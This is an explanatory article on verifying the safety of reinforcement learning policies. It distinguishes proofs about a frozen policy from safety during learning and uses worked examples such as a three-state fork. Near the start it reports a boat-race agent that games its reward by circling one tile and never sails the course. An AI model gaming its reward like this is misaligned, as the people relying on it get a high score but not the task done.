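# Safety of a fixed policy and safety during learning in the verification of reinforcement learning

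## Reinforcement learning, its two time scales, and what verification means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers use it for walking robots, board games, code completion, ride-hailing and training large language models, where scoring an outcome is easier than specifying the behaviour by hand. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. It was developed around conventional programs, whose code stays fixed while someone reasons about it. Training repeatedly changes a reinforcement learning agent's rule of behaviour, sometimes after the agent has gone into service, so a proof of safety needs some care in stating what it covers.

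### States, actions and policies

The usual mathematical model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Alechina and Logan's lecture slides, *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and Temporal Logic*, define it by six parts: a finite set of states S, an initial state s₀, a set of actions A, a transition function p, a reward function r and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each transition. The discount factor is at most 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

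A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, possibly at random. Following a policy from s₀ produces a run, a sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Many tasks break into episodes, such as one game or one trip through a maze, after which the environment resets to a starting state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

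J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ].

A high value of J is no evidence of safety. Alechina and Logan describe a simulated boat race in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the arrow's direction and loses a little for going the wrong way. The agent learned to score well by shuttling back and forth over a single tile, and it never sailed the course. Anyone who cares about a particular kind of failure therefore has to state and check it separately from the reward.

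### Learning and exploration

Reinforcement learning assumes that the agent does not know the transition function, so the agent has to learn by acting. If it knew the function, it could compute the best policy without taking any actions.

Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, shows how. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each a guess at the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each action it compares the old guess with what just happened, a reward r and a new state s′, and moves the guess part of the way:

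Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If α = 0.5, the first estimate is 0, and the action earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, the estimate moves to 0.5 on the first update, 0.75 on the second and 0.875 on the third. The table implies a policy, which is to take the action with the highest estimate in each state. A change in the table can change this policy, which is called a policy update. Methods that use neural networks also turn one policy into another, but they adjust the network's weights instead of a table.

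An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate often settles on a worse action than the best one available. On a standard set of 2,000 test problems with ten actions each, such an agent found the best action in only about a third of them, because after a few unluckily low early rewards from that action, it never tried it again. Agents therefore explore by taking some actions to gain information, even when other actions have higher estimates. The simplest scheme, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε.

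The policy an agent learns can therefore differ from the policy it uses to collect data. The first is called the target policy and the second the behaviour policy. Cliff walking, a small gridworld, shows the difference. The agent must walk from a start square to a goal square with a cliff between them. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for a fall, which also returns it to the start. Q-learning with ε = 0.1 learns the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff. An agent that followed this route exactly would never fall. During training, however, one move in ten is random, and one random move in four leads off the cliff, so the agent has a 2.5% chance of falling on each square by the edge. Sarsa, a related method, takes its own exploratory moves into account when it estimates values, and it learns a longer path away from the edge. It scores higher than Q-learning during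 training, although its route is worse for an agent that has stopped exploring.

In a simulator, a fall wastes only computing time. Alechina and Logan point out that a learning agent will try all possible actions, including unsafe ones, which is acceptable in simulation but not in reality.

### Two counters

The index t counts environment steps, each consisting of one action and the change of state that follows. The index k counts learning steps, each an update that turns policy πₖ into policy πₖ₊₁. The policy picks actions within an episode, and the learning rule picks policies across training. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on agents that keep learning after deployment, defines the learning rule as a function from the agent's whole history of actions and observations to a probability distribution over policies. An unlucky run of observations can thus lead to a different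 next policy, and an exploratory action affects which policies the rule picks later.

The relative speed of the two counters varies greatly between methods. Tabular Q-learning performs an update after every action, so k and t advance together, and the policy can change in the middle of an episode. Other methods keep the policy fixed while they collect a large batch of data. Cursor Tab, a code-completion system that Behdin and colleagues discuss, handles over 400 million requests a day. Each cycle of deployment and data collection takes one and a half to two hours, so each version handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests before the next one replaces it.

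Resets also affect the counters differently. At the end of an episode, the environment returns to a starting state and t can restart from zero. Policy updates are not undone, so the next episode begins with the updated policy rather than π₀.

A policy is frozen when its updates stop, so t keeps increasing while k stays constant. A learning run, by contrast, is everything the agent does during training, including its exploration and updates. The cliff walker falls during its learning run, but not when it follows the frozen shortest-path policy it eventually learns.

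### Safety properties

Computer scientists had a precise definition of safety long before they applied it to learning. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set. A safety property requires that some "bad thing" never happens, where the bad thing, such as a crash, must be irremediable. Any execution that violates the property therefore reaches a point after which no continuation could satisfy it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a robot reaching the loading dock, and this must remain possible after any finite sequence of states. A proof of safety alone does not show that a controller completes its task, since a robot that never moves satisfies "never hit anything".

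For an agent in an MDP, the simplest safety property picks out a set of unsafe states and requires that the agent never enters one:

for all t ≥ 0, sₜ is not an unsafe state.

When the environment or the policy involves chance, this is often too strict a requirement. A weaker one is that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most some small number δ. Such a bound means little unless it specifies how long the agent runs. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of crashing at each step, independently of earlier steps. The risk of a crash is about 1% over ten steps and 63% over a thousand, and a crash is certain over an unlimited run.

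### Proof and testing

Testing means running the system and observing what it does. Formal verification means building a mathematical model of the system and proving either that a property holds for every behaviour the model allows, or that the total probability of behaviours that violate it stays below a given bound.

A policy that crashes in one episode out of a thousand has a 37% chance of completing a thousand independent test episodes without a crash. To be 95% confident that the true crash rate is below one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 episodes without a crash. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, the tester needs about three million. Even then, the result applies only to the mix of starting conditions the tester sampled. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe a further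 difficulty specific to agents: a policy helps determine which states it meets next, so small errors can accumulate and produce a violation only after a long time.

A proof applies only to the model it uses, so if the model leaves out wind, the proof doesn't establish safety in wind. This is a bigger problem in reinforcement learning than elsewhere, because a verifier needs the transition probabilities, either exactly or within bounds, and people usually turn to reinforcement learning because they don't know them. Even small errors in these probabilities can matter a great deal. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a state in which one action either leaves the agent where it is or moves it to a second state. If the probability of moving is zero, an agent that keeps repeating the action never reaches the second state. If the probability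 is positive, however small, the agent eventually reaches it with probability 1. If the second state is a crash, a rounding error in this probability can be the difference between an agent that never crashes and one that, over an unlimited run, crashes with probability 1.

To state properties so that a computer can check them, researchers use temporal logic, which adds words about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The two that matter most are "always" (often written G, for "globally") and "eventually" (F, for "future"). Jothimurugan and colleagues specify the job of a warehouse robot as "Eventually g ∧ Always ¬o", where g marks the target location and o an obstacle: at some point the robot gets to the target, and at no point does it hit an obstacle. The first half is a liveness property and the second a safety property. For systems that involve chance, a further operator puts a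 bound on a probability. It comes from a logic named PCTL, according to PRISM's *The P operator*, a page in the manual of PRISM, a program that checks such formulas automatically against a model. One example from PRISM is

P<0.01 [ F "error" ]

This means that the probability of the system eventually reaching an error state is less than 0.01. With "unsafe" in place of "error", it is the bounded safety property with δ just under 0.01.

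### The fork

The smallest useful example is deterministic, with three states in which the agent must act and two actions, a and b.

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ (start) | l | r |
| l (left) | goal | crash |
| r (right) | crash | goal |

Every episode starts in s₀ and ends after two environment steps, at the goal or in a crash. The safety property is "always not crash". Policy A takes action a in every state, so its run goes from s₀ through l to the goal. Policy B takes action b in every state, so its run goes from s₀ through r to the goal.

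### A verified policy and a changing agent

For most of the field's history, developers trained an agent, froze it and then deployed it. Behdin and colleagues call this the train-then-fix approach and cite AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example. Verification has also largely focused on policies that are frozen after training. Marzari and colleagues survey methods that certify a policy after training and sort them by whether they examine a single decision or a sequence of decisions. The decisions in a sequence are all environment steps taken under the same policy.

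*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) observes that many trained policies fail verification, so the developer has to train another and check again. The paper's method uses the verifier's counterexamples to correct the failed policy. On one benchmark, in which a car must climb a hill, it turned an unsafe policy into a safe one in 53 of 60 runs. Each correction is another learning step, and the verification result for the old policy does not automatically apply to the new one.

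A policy may also keep changing after deployment. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system for matching drivers to riders that updates itself from live results. Its developers admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and tested it at length by switching between policies in live service. Behdin and colleagues want more systems of this kind. Some object that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it exhaustively before release, but they reply that the world changes around a fixed policy, which then either degrades or needs human intervention. This is a good reason not to rely on an old proof, whose model may no longer match the world, but it proves nothing about the updated policies. For those, Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring and keeping a fallback policy in reserve. Keeping the original training safe does not guarantee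 that later changes will be safe either. *SafeAdapt* (2026) points to safe-training methods that protect an agent while it learns one task but do not directly address what happens when someone later adapts the policy to another.

What does verifying a policy prove, and what does it leave unproved about the learning process that produced the policy and will keep changing it?

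## What a proof about a fixed policy establishes

A frozen policy leaves no choices open. In every state, the environment model gives the probability of each outcome of each action, and the policy gives the probability of choosing that action. Multiplying the two and adding over the actions gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′:

P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

These numbers define the policy's induced Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. Gross and Spieker (2024) give a small example in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*. An agent in position A moves up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Moving up leads to B with probability 0.2 and to C with probability 0.8, while moving down leads to C with probability 0.4 and to D with probability 0.6. The agent therefore reaches B with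 probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, D with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and C, which it can reach either way, with probability 0.24 + 0.28 = 0.52. The chain has no actions left to choose, so all that remains is to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

### The crash probability of the fork

Take the fork from the previous section, and let the policy play a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p in every state. Policy A is the case p = 1 and policy B the case p = 0. From l, action b leads to the crash, so the crash probability there is 1 − p. From r, action a leads to the crash, so it is p. The agent enters l with probability p and r with probability 1 − p, which gives

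P(crash) = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The crash probability is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 1/2 when p = 1/2. If it must be at most 1%, the policy meets the requirement only when p is below about 0.005 or above about 0.995.

Larger chains need the same reasoning in the form of a system of equations. Write x(s) for the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. Everywhere else it is the average over the next states:

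x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · x(s′)

The equation for the probability of a crash covers runs of any length, even when the agent can loop. Suppose that at each step an agent stays where it is with probability 0.98, crashes with probability 0.01 and reaches the goal with probability 0.01. The probability x that it eventually crashes satisfies x = 0.98x + 0.01, so x = 0.5. A tester who watched ten steps at a time would see a crash in only about 9% of the trials.

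For policy A, the calculation proves that the agent never crashes, however many episodes it runs. The proof does not cover a policy with p = 0.9, which crashes in 18% of episodes.

### Single decisions and whole trajectories

Many tools for verifying neural networks don't build such a chain. Marzari and colleagues call this approach step-wise verification and contrast it with multi-step verification, which follows the policy and the environment together over time.

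A step-wise problem consists of the policy network f, a set X of inputs, and a set Y of outputs that count as unsafe. The policy violates the property if some input in X produces an output in Y. In the survey's example, a robot reads distances from a laser scanner and scores three actions: forward, left and right. X contains every reading that sensor noise could produce when an obstacle is directly ahead, and the check must show that "forward" does not get the highest score for any of them. The check does not involve the environment's dynamics, because the property already treats driving forward here as unsafe.

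The multi-step question is whether any trajectory that starts in a given set of initial states, with the agent following f, can reach an unsafe state. The answer depends on the environment's dynamics as well as on f.

Each kind of check can pass a policy that the other fails. On the fork, policy A plays a in state r, which would cause a crash. A step-wise check of r reports a violation, but policy A never goes to r and its crash probability is zero. In the opposite case, which is more dangerous, every decision passes its check but small errors add up. Suppose a check establishes that no steering decision moves a car more than 2 centimetres off its line. If every decision moves the car 2 centimetres in the same direction, it uses up a 50-centimetre margin in 25 steps.

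Step-wise tools are nevertheless more mature than multi-step ones, because they don't have to model the environment. The survey found no standard benchmarks for multi-step methods.

### Bounding the output of a network

Bound propagation is the leading step-wise method. Researchers use it to try to prove that an inequality holds for every input in a region, including the infinitely many that nobody tests.

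A one-neuron network is enough to show how it works. Let x, between −1 and 1, measure how far an obstacle lies to the left or right of a vehicle's path. Let F(x) be the network's score for braking minus its score for accelerating, so the vehicle brakes whenever F(x) > 0. Suppose that

F(x) = ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The simplest approach bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −x/2 is at least −0.5, so F(x) is at least −0.4. This settles nothing, since the bound is below zero. It is also too pessimistic: −x/2 is lowest at x = 1, where ReLU(x) is 1 and not 0.

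A better bound depends on x. Any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(x). With α = 1/2, the two terms in x cancel and F(x) ≥ 0.1 over the whole range, which proves that the vehicle always brakes. With α = 0 or α = 1, the bound would again be −0.4. Modern verifiers therefore search for a good slope automatically. When no slope works, they split the region into pieces and bound each piece separately. Splitting at x = 0 would also have worked here, because ReLU(x) is a straight line on each side.

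For a network with many layers, the verifier replaces each curved or kinked operation with straight lines above and below it, then combines them into one linear lower bound for the whole network. A linear function over a box has its minimum at a corner, so the minimum is easy to find. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes α,β-CROWN, a program that does this for tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. The program finished first of the thirteen tools listed in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

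The number of pieces can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Finding every input on which a policy acts unsafely, which a developer might want to do to repair the policy, is even harder. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network in the survey by Marzari and colleagues, computing the exact answer took 6,352 seconds. A probabilistic method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

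### Carrying the bounds through time

Bound propagation can also answer multi-step questions, if the verifier puts the environment into the calculation. Given a policy π and deterministic dynamics T, the next state is

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, π(sₜ))

The verifier starts with a box of initial states, computes a box that contains every possible next state, and uses that box as the input for the following step. If no box up to step K contains an unsafe state, the policy is safe for K steps, but the proof does not cover later steps. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) seek guarantees of this kind in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, for example that a drone flying through a set of obstacles will not collide with any of them in its first 50 steps.

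Each box that bound propagation computes is a little larger than necessary, and the excess accumulates over successive steps. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) show this in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* with a tiny network whose true output is always 0. Bound propagation gives a range of 0 to 1 after one step, 0 to 2 after two and 0 to 3 after three. A requirement that the output stay at or below 2 can therefore be proved after two steps but is neither proved nor disproved after three, although the true output is still 0.

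An exact method, which encodes all the steps as one optimisation problem, avoids this growth but takes longer. Hosseini and colleagues combined the two methods to check the tilt of a simulated lunar lander. Looking one step ahead took at most a tenth of a second, while looking ten steps ahead took between 396 and 553 seconds, depending on the permitted tilt.

Extending the sequence of boxes won't work for an unlimited run, and no algorithm can settle every case of the problem. Some cases can be solved with an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all the initial states and that the agent never leaves once inside. If the set contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe forever. Hosseini and colleagues looked for invariants for three policies that balance a pole on a cart, with four different limits on the pole's angle. One policy passed at all four limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each.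 Another failed at all four. For the third, the search exceeded its time limit of 10,000 seconds at two of the angles.

### Model checking a trained policy

The methods described so far check whether a bad outcome is possible. When the environment involves chance, a bad outcome often is possible, so it is more useful to know how probable it is. Gross and Spieker find this probability by building the Markov chain induced by a trained policy and passing it to Storm, a program that computes the probability that a temporal-logic formula holds.

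Their procedure starts in the initial state and computes the network's action probabilities there. It keeps every action with a probability above zero, adds every state those actions can lead to, and repeats the process in each new state until it finds no new ones. It then multiplies the transition probabilities by the action probabilities, as in the formula at the start of this section. Finally, Storm computes the probability of an outcome such as an eventual collision.

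The size of the network hardly matters, because the procedure only queries it and never looks inside. The number of reachable states matters a great deal. Gross and Spieker tested three simplified games:

| Game and property | States | Transitions | Probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 496 | 2,000 | 0.70 | 11 s |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 15,625 | 892,165 | 0.84 | 1,325 s |
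| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 40,960 | 270,336 | 1.00 | 1,313 s |

Nearly all of this time went into building the chain. The method also requires a finite number of states and actions, and a memoryless policy, which chooses each action based only on the current state.

More recently, in *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to decide each year which of three bridges to repair under a shared budget. Its network had four layers of 512 neurons. The full environment model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions, but the chain for this policy had only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and the check took 51 seconds. It found a 3.55% probability that a bridge would fail within 20 years. A separate check of the full model showed that the best possible policy would reduce this to zero, so the risk came from what the trained policy had learned.

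### Certificates

A third method replaces the list of states and the step-by-step boxes with a function V that gives each state a non-negative number, which can be thought of as its level of danger. V is at most 1 in every initial state and at least β in every unsafe state, for some β above 1. Under the policy, the expected value of V must never rise from one step to the next, so the values of V over time form what mathematicians call a supermartingale. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at or below 1 reaches β with probability at most 1/β, so the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is also at most 1/β. Barrier functions serve a similar purpose in deterministic systems.

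The certificate in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) guarantees a probability of at least 1 − 1/β that a controller reaches its goal while avoiding unsafe states. To find a certificate, researchers often train a second neural network to represent V and then prove that this network meets the certificate's conditions everywhere. These conditions are inequalities over a region of states, so bound propagation can check them.

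The fork also has a certificate. For the policy with p = 0.9, let V be 1 at s₀, 0.56 at l, 5 at r, 5.56 at the crash and 0 at the goal. From s₀, the expected next value is 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 5, which is 1, so V does not rise in expectation. The conditions also hold at l and r. The certificate therefore bounds the crash probability by 1/5.56, or 18%, which is exactly the probability from the formula.

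If an update raises p to 0.95, the crash probability falls to 9.5%. The new policy is safer, but the old certificate fails, so the policy needs a new one. In state r, the agent now plays a, the action that crashes, 95% of the time, and the expected next value is 0.95 × 5.56 = 5.28, above the value of 5 at r. *VeRecycle* (2025) defines a certificate for a specific combination of system, policy and specification, and this example shows why the definition has to include the policy.

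### What the proofs assume, and what an update breaks

All these methods assume that the weights are frozen. *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification* (Nasir and Zenati, 2025) treats a trained deterministic policy and its environment as an autonomous system, in which the next state depends only on the present one. If learning continues, the next state also depends on the current policy, so the same state can lead to different next states at different times. The July 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues covers only verification after training, and its problem statements include a trained network, a set of inputs or initial states, and a property, but no learning rule.

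An update breaks this assumption by definition, and even a small change, or one that improves the policy, may not preserve safety. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, reports a case in which safety was lost. Language models wrote and edited the weights of small networks that drive a simulated taxi. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. A round of edits raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. This is possible because the share counts all states equally, including those the taxi never visits, while one bad choice on the taxi's actual route is enough to fail. A language model made these edits, not a reinforcement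 learning algorithm, but in either case a proof about the old policy does not cover the new one.

The proofs also assume that the environment model is correct. In the bridge study, Gross cautions that the deterioration rates are artificial, so the 3.55% applies only to the modelled bridges. A model can also be too narrow. In the taxi experiments, six networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked them in a model with three jobs, four succeeded with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The two models behave identically until the second job is done, and the earlier proof did not cover anything after that point.

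A correct model stays correct after a policy update, but modelling errors that did not matter before can start to matter. The induced chain of policy A contains only s₀, l and the goal, so a modelling error about r would not invalidate the proof about A. At p = 0.99, the agent enters r in one episode out of a hundred, and the same error could cause a proof to miss a crash.

A proof also depends on its set of initial states. The kind of guarantee that Wu and colleagues seek covers a stated number of steps from those states. Updating the policy between episodes does not affect this condition, because the environment resets. After an update mid-episode, the new policy starts from whatever state the agent has reached, and even a new proof for that policy does not apply if that state is outside the proof's set of initial states.

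Finally, the agent must select its actions in deployment as it did in the proof. Many trained networks output a probability for each action, and the agent can either draw an action at random from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. For the same trained network in Crazy Climber, Gross and Spieker found a collision probability of 1 with random draws and 0 with the most probable action. Both results are correct because the two methods induce different chains. A developer who verifies the agent with the second method and deploys it with the first has a valid proof, but it doesn't cover the deployed agent.

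Exploration breaks this condition even if the weights stay the same. If policy A explores on the fork with ε = 0.1, half of its random actions are b, so p becomes 0.95 and the crash probability rises from 0 to 9.5%.

Ladner and colleagues point out a smaller mismatch: many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, while a computer runs the network with rounded ones. Near the boundary between two actions, rounding can change which one the policy selects. In the 2026 competition, the organisers had to create a separate category for counterexamples that violated a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001.

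After a policy update, a developer can keep the environment model, the requirement and the initial states, but must check the chain, the boxes or the certificate again unless the guarantee comes from something outside the policy, such as a shield. This is because π(a | s) multiplies every term in the formula for P(s, s′).

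## Three safety properties of a learning agent and how they come apart

The induced Markov chain does not include a learning rule. To predict a learning agent's behavior, one must know its position, its current policy, and whatever will change that policy.

### Learning as a larger system

*Reinforcement Teaching* (2022), a paper in which one program learns to steer another program's training, treats the learner's parameters (the weights, for a neural network) as the state of the learning process. Each update turns the current parameters into the next ones, so the parameters form a Markov chain if neither the data nor the algorithm retains information about earlier parameters. Reinforcement learning usually violates that condition because the data come from actions that earlier policies chose, and many agents store these data and learn from them repeatedly. The widely used optimiser Adam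 also keeps running averages of past gradients. In these cases, the learning process is a Markov chain only if the state also includes the stored data and the running averages.

A learning agent's state then has three parts: the environment state s, the policy parameters θ, and the stored data D, which include anything else the algorithm remembers. One environment step changes them as follows:

1. The agent draws an action a from its behaviour policy, which depends on θ and may add exploration.
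2. The environment moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a).
3. The agent adds the transition and its reward to D.
4. The learning rule either leaves θ alone or computes new parameters from θ and D.

The triple (s, θ, D) follows a fixed rule even though the policy changes. Without exploration or the fourth step, s follows the Markov chain induced by a frozen policy. In tabular Q-learning, θ is the table of estimates, and D needs to hold only the latest transition.

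The larger system is much harder to check. The fork has five states, counting the goal and the crash. If its policy parameter p can take 101 values, there are 505 combinations of state and policy, not counting the data. A neural network's weights can take too many values for anyone to list the combinations.

### Three definitions

Suppose training performs K updates and so produces the policies π₀, π₁, …, π_K. Let Pₖ be the probability that policy πₖ, frozen and started from an initial state, ever reaches an unsafe state. For a tolerance δ, which may be zero, the three properties are:

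- Final-policy safety: P_K ≤ δ.
- Every-policy safety: Pₖ ≤ δ for every k from 0 to K.
- Learning-run safety: the probability that any state sₜ visited during the learning run is unsafe is at most δ.

The first two properties concern what would happen if someone stopped training at a certain point and ran the policy unchanged. Learning-run safety concerns the one training run that actually takes place, during which the policy changes, the agent explores, and a safety device or a person may intervene.

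Chance also affects which policies training produces, so a guarantee about policies often contains two bounds. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policy of every episode has an expected cost of at most d. The chance that training produces any policy over this limit is therefore at most 2δ. The guarantee is a form of every-policy safety, with expected cost in place of the probability of a crash.

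Existing terms don't always match these definitions. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) sorts methods by whether they provide safety "after convergence" or "during training". Safety after convergence is final-policy safety. The formal definition of safety during training requires each intermediate policy to belong to the set of policies whose own trajectories satisfy the constraints at every step. This is every-policy safety with no tolerance. Despite the name, it is not learning-run safety, because the definition does not cover the trajectory that results when one policy takes over from another.

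In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) draw a different distinction, between "eventual safety" and "learning safety". In their method, an automatic teacher watches a learning agent, the student, and moves it to a safe state whenever it enters one of a set of trigger states. Eventual safety is final-policy safety, since it concerns the student's policy once the teacher has gone. Learning safety is learning-run safety, and means that the student never violates a constraint while it trains under the teacher. They prove the two properties under different conditions and note that eventual safety implies nothing about learning safety.

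Most work has aimed at the final policy. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) observes that the field traditionally overlooks the quality of an agent's policy during learning. The paper applies this criticism to many methods that state the safety requirement in temporal logic, because they constrain the learnt policy but offer no safety during learning.

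### Safe endpoints, unsafe path

Suppose the route through l on the fork is about to close, so the agent has to change from policy A to policy B. It lowers p from 1 to 0 in 100 equal steps and runs one episode at each of the 101 values. An episode crashes with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected number of crashes is

Σ 2p(1 − p) = 33.3, summed over p = 0, 0.01, 0.02, …, 1

The first and last policies never crash, so the run starts safely and achieves final-policy safety. The other 99 policies all exceed a 1% limit on crash probability. The chance of completing the run without a crash is about 2 in 10¹⁹.

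Smaller steps lead to more crashes. With n steps in place of 100, the expected number of crashes is (n² − 1)/(3n), or roughly n/3. That is about 3 crashes for ten steps, about 333 for a thousand, and none for a single jump from p = 1 to p = 0. Smaller steps keep the agent running dangerous policies for longer, so gradual change, though often a sensible precaution, is harmful here.

Ordinary training produces a milder version of the same pattern. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) counted safety violations while a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic, trained without protection. Violations accumulated early, then the total levelled off as the policy learned to avoid them. An evaluation at the end of training would have missed most of these violations.

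An agent that makes only updates leading to another safe policy can satisfy every-policy safety throughout and still miss the best safe policy. On the fork, with a limit of 1%, such an agent could never get from A to B in small steps, because the safe values of p form two separate pieces, one near 0 and one near 1. Vignola and colleagues start their algorithm from policies known to be safe, and they point out that safe updates may not lead from there to every other safe policy. Their optimality theorem therefore compares the final policy only with others in the connected region that the algorithm can reach.

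On the fork, however, the obstacle comes from the way the policy is built. A single number p governs the choice in all three states. Suppose instead that the agent plays a with probability x in s₀, y in l and z in r. Then

P(crash) = x(1 − y) + (1 − x)z

Policy A is x = y = z = 1 and policy B is x = y = z = 0. The agent can now get from one to the other without any risk, if it makes the changes in the right order:

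| Stage | Action in s₀ | Action in l | Action in r | P(crash) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | a | a | a | 0 |
| Correct the choice in r | a | a | b | 0 |
| Change the choice in s₀ | b | a | b | 0 |
| Change the choice in l (policy B) | b | b | b | 0 |

Each change can be as gradual as the developer likes. The agent never visits r while z falls, both branches lead to the goal while x falls, and the agent no longer visits l while y falls.

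Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023), in *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. If a policy has separate action probabilities for every state, the set of policies that reach any given level of performance is connected, so a continuous path that never drops below that level joins any two of them. With a reward that penalises unsafe states, performance can stand for safety. Their path from policy π₁ to policy π₂ mixes the two in each state according to μ₁(s) and μ₂(s), the fractions of time that each policy spends there:

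π(a | s) = [α μ₁(s) π₁(a | s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s) π₂(a | s)] / [α μ₁(s) + (1 − α) μ₂(s)]

As α goes from 1 to 0, the mixture changes from π₁ to π₂. On the fork, only A visits l and only B visits r, so the mixture uses A's action in l and B's action in r, and α affects only the choice in s₀. This is the middle step in the table. The proof assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. That is false on the fork, so the path there needs an extra step at each end. Zeng and colleagues extend the result to a class of very large neural networks, so a network policy may also have a safe path.

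A learning agent may not find the path. The first step corrects the choice in r, a state that policy A never visits, so the agent can't learn the correction from its own experience while following A. If it changes its choice in s₀ first, it reaches r, takes the wrong action there and crashes. The agent therefore needs to know about r beforehand, from a model or a simulator.

### Safe policies, unsafe switch

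Every-policy safety doesn't guarantee a safe run either. If the agent starts an episode on the fork under policy A, its first action takes it to l. If an update then replaces A with B, the agent takes action b in l and crashes. This switch causes a crash every time, even though each policy, frozen and started from s₀, crashes with probability zero.

Control theorists know this problem from switched systems, such as a car with a manual gearbox, which follow different dynamics in different modes. Anand, Jungers and colleagues (2025), in *On the Completeness and Ordering of Path-Complete Barrier Functions*, write such a system as

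xₜ₊₁ = f_σ(t)(xₜ)

where σ(t) is the mode at time t. They count the system as safe only if it avoids the unsafe states under every possible sequence of modes. In a learning agent, the modes are the policies and the learning rule chooses the sequence.

A barrier function can prove this kind of safety. It is at most zero in every initial state, positive in every unsafe state, and never rises from one step to the next. If one function meets these conditions for all modes, the system stays safe however it switches between them. The fork has no common barrier. The function would have to be at most zero in s₀, and it could not rise when A moves from s₀ to l or when B moves from l to the crash. It would therefore be at most zero at the crash, where it has to be positive.

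A and B have separate barriers, each a valid certificate for its own policy. A's barrier is 0 in s₀, l and the goal, and 1 in r and the crash. B's barrier swaps the values for l and r. To cover a switch, the new policy's barrier value after a step must also be no higher than the old policy's value before it. When A moves from s₀ to l and B takes over, the value rises from 0 to 1, so the check correctly fails.

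Anand and colleagues use a graph to record which sequences of modes a proof covers. They show that if the graph omits even one possible sequence, some unsafe system will satisfy all the proof's conditions. Proving each policy safe separately amounts to using a graph in which every policy is followed only by itself. That graph omits the sequence "A, then B", and the fork is an unsafe system that satisfies the proofs' conditions.

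*Hybrid Controller for Wind Turbine Generators to Ensure Adequate Frequency Response* (2018) gives a simpler local condition. A switch is safe if the current state lies in the new mode's region of safety, the set of states from which that mode stays within bounds. In the fork example, B's region contains s₀, r and the goal, so updating to B is safe before the first action or after the episode, but not in l.

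Shorten, Wirth and colleagues explain in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* that switching can also destabilise systems that are stable on their own. Consider a state (x, y) and two rules. The first moves it to (2y, 0) and the second to (0, 2x). Either rule, applied twice in a row, brings every state to (0, 0). Alternating between them takes (1, 0) to (0, 2), then to (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), without limit. Slow switching prevents this growth because each rule then has time to bring the state to (0, 0). Control theorists call the required wait between switches the dwell time.

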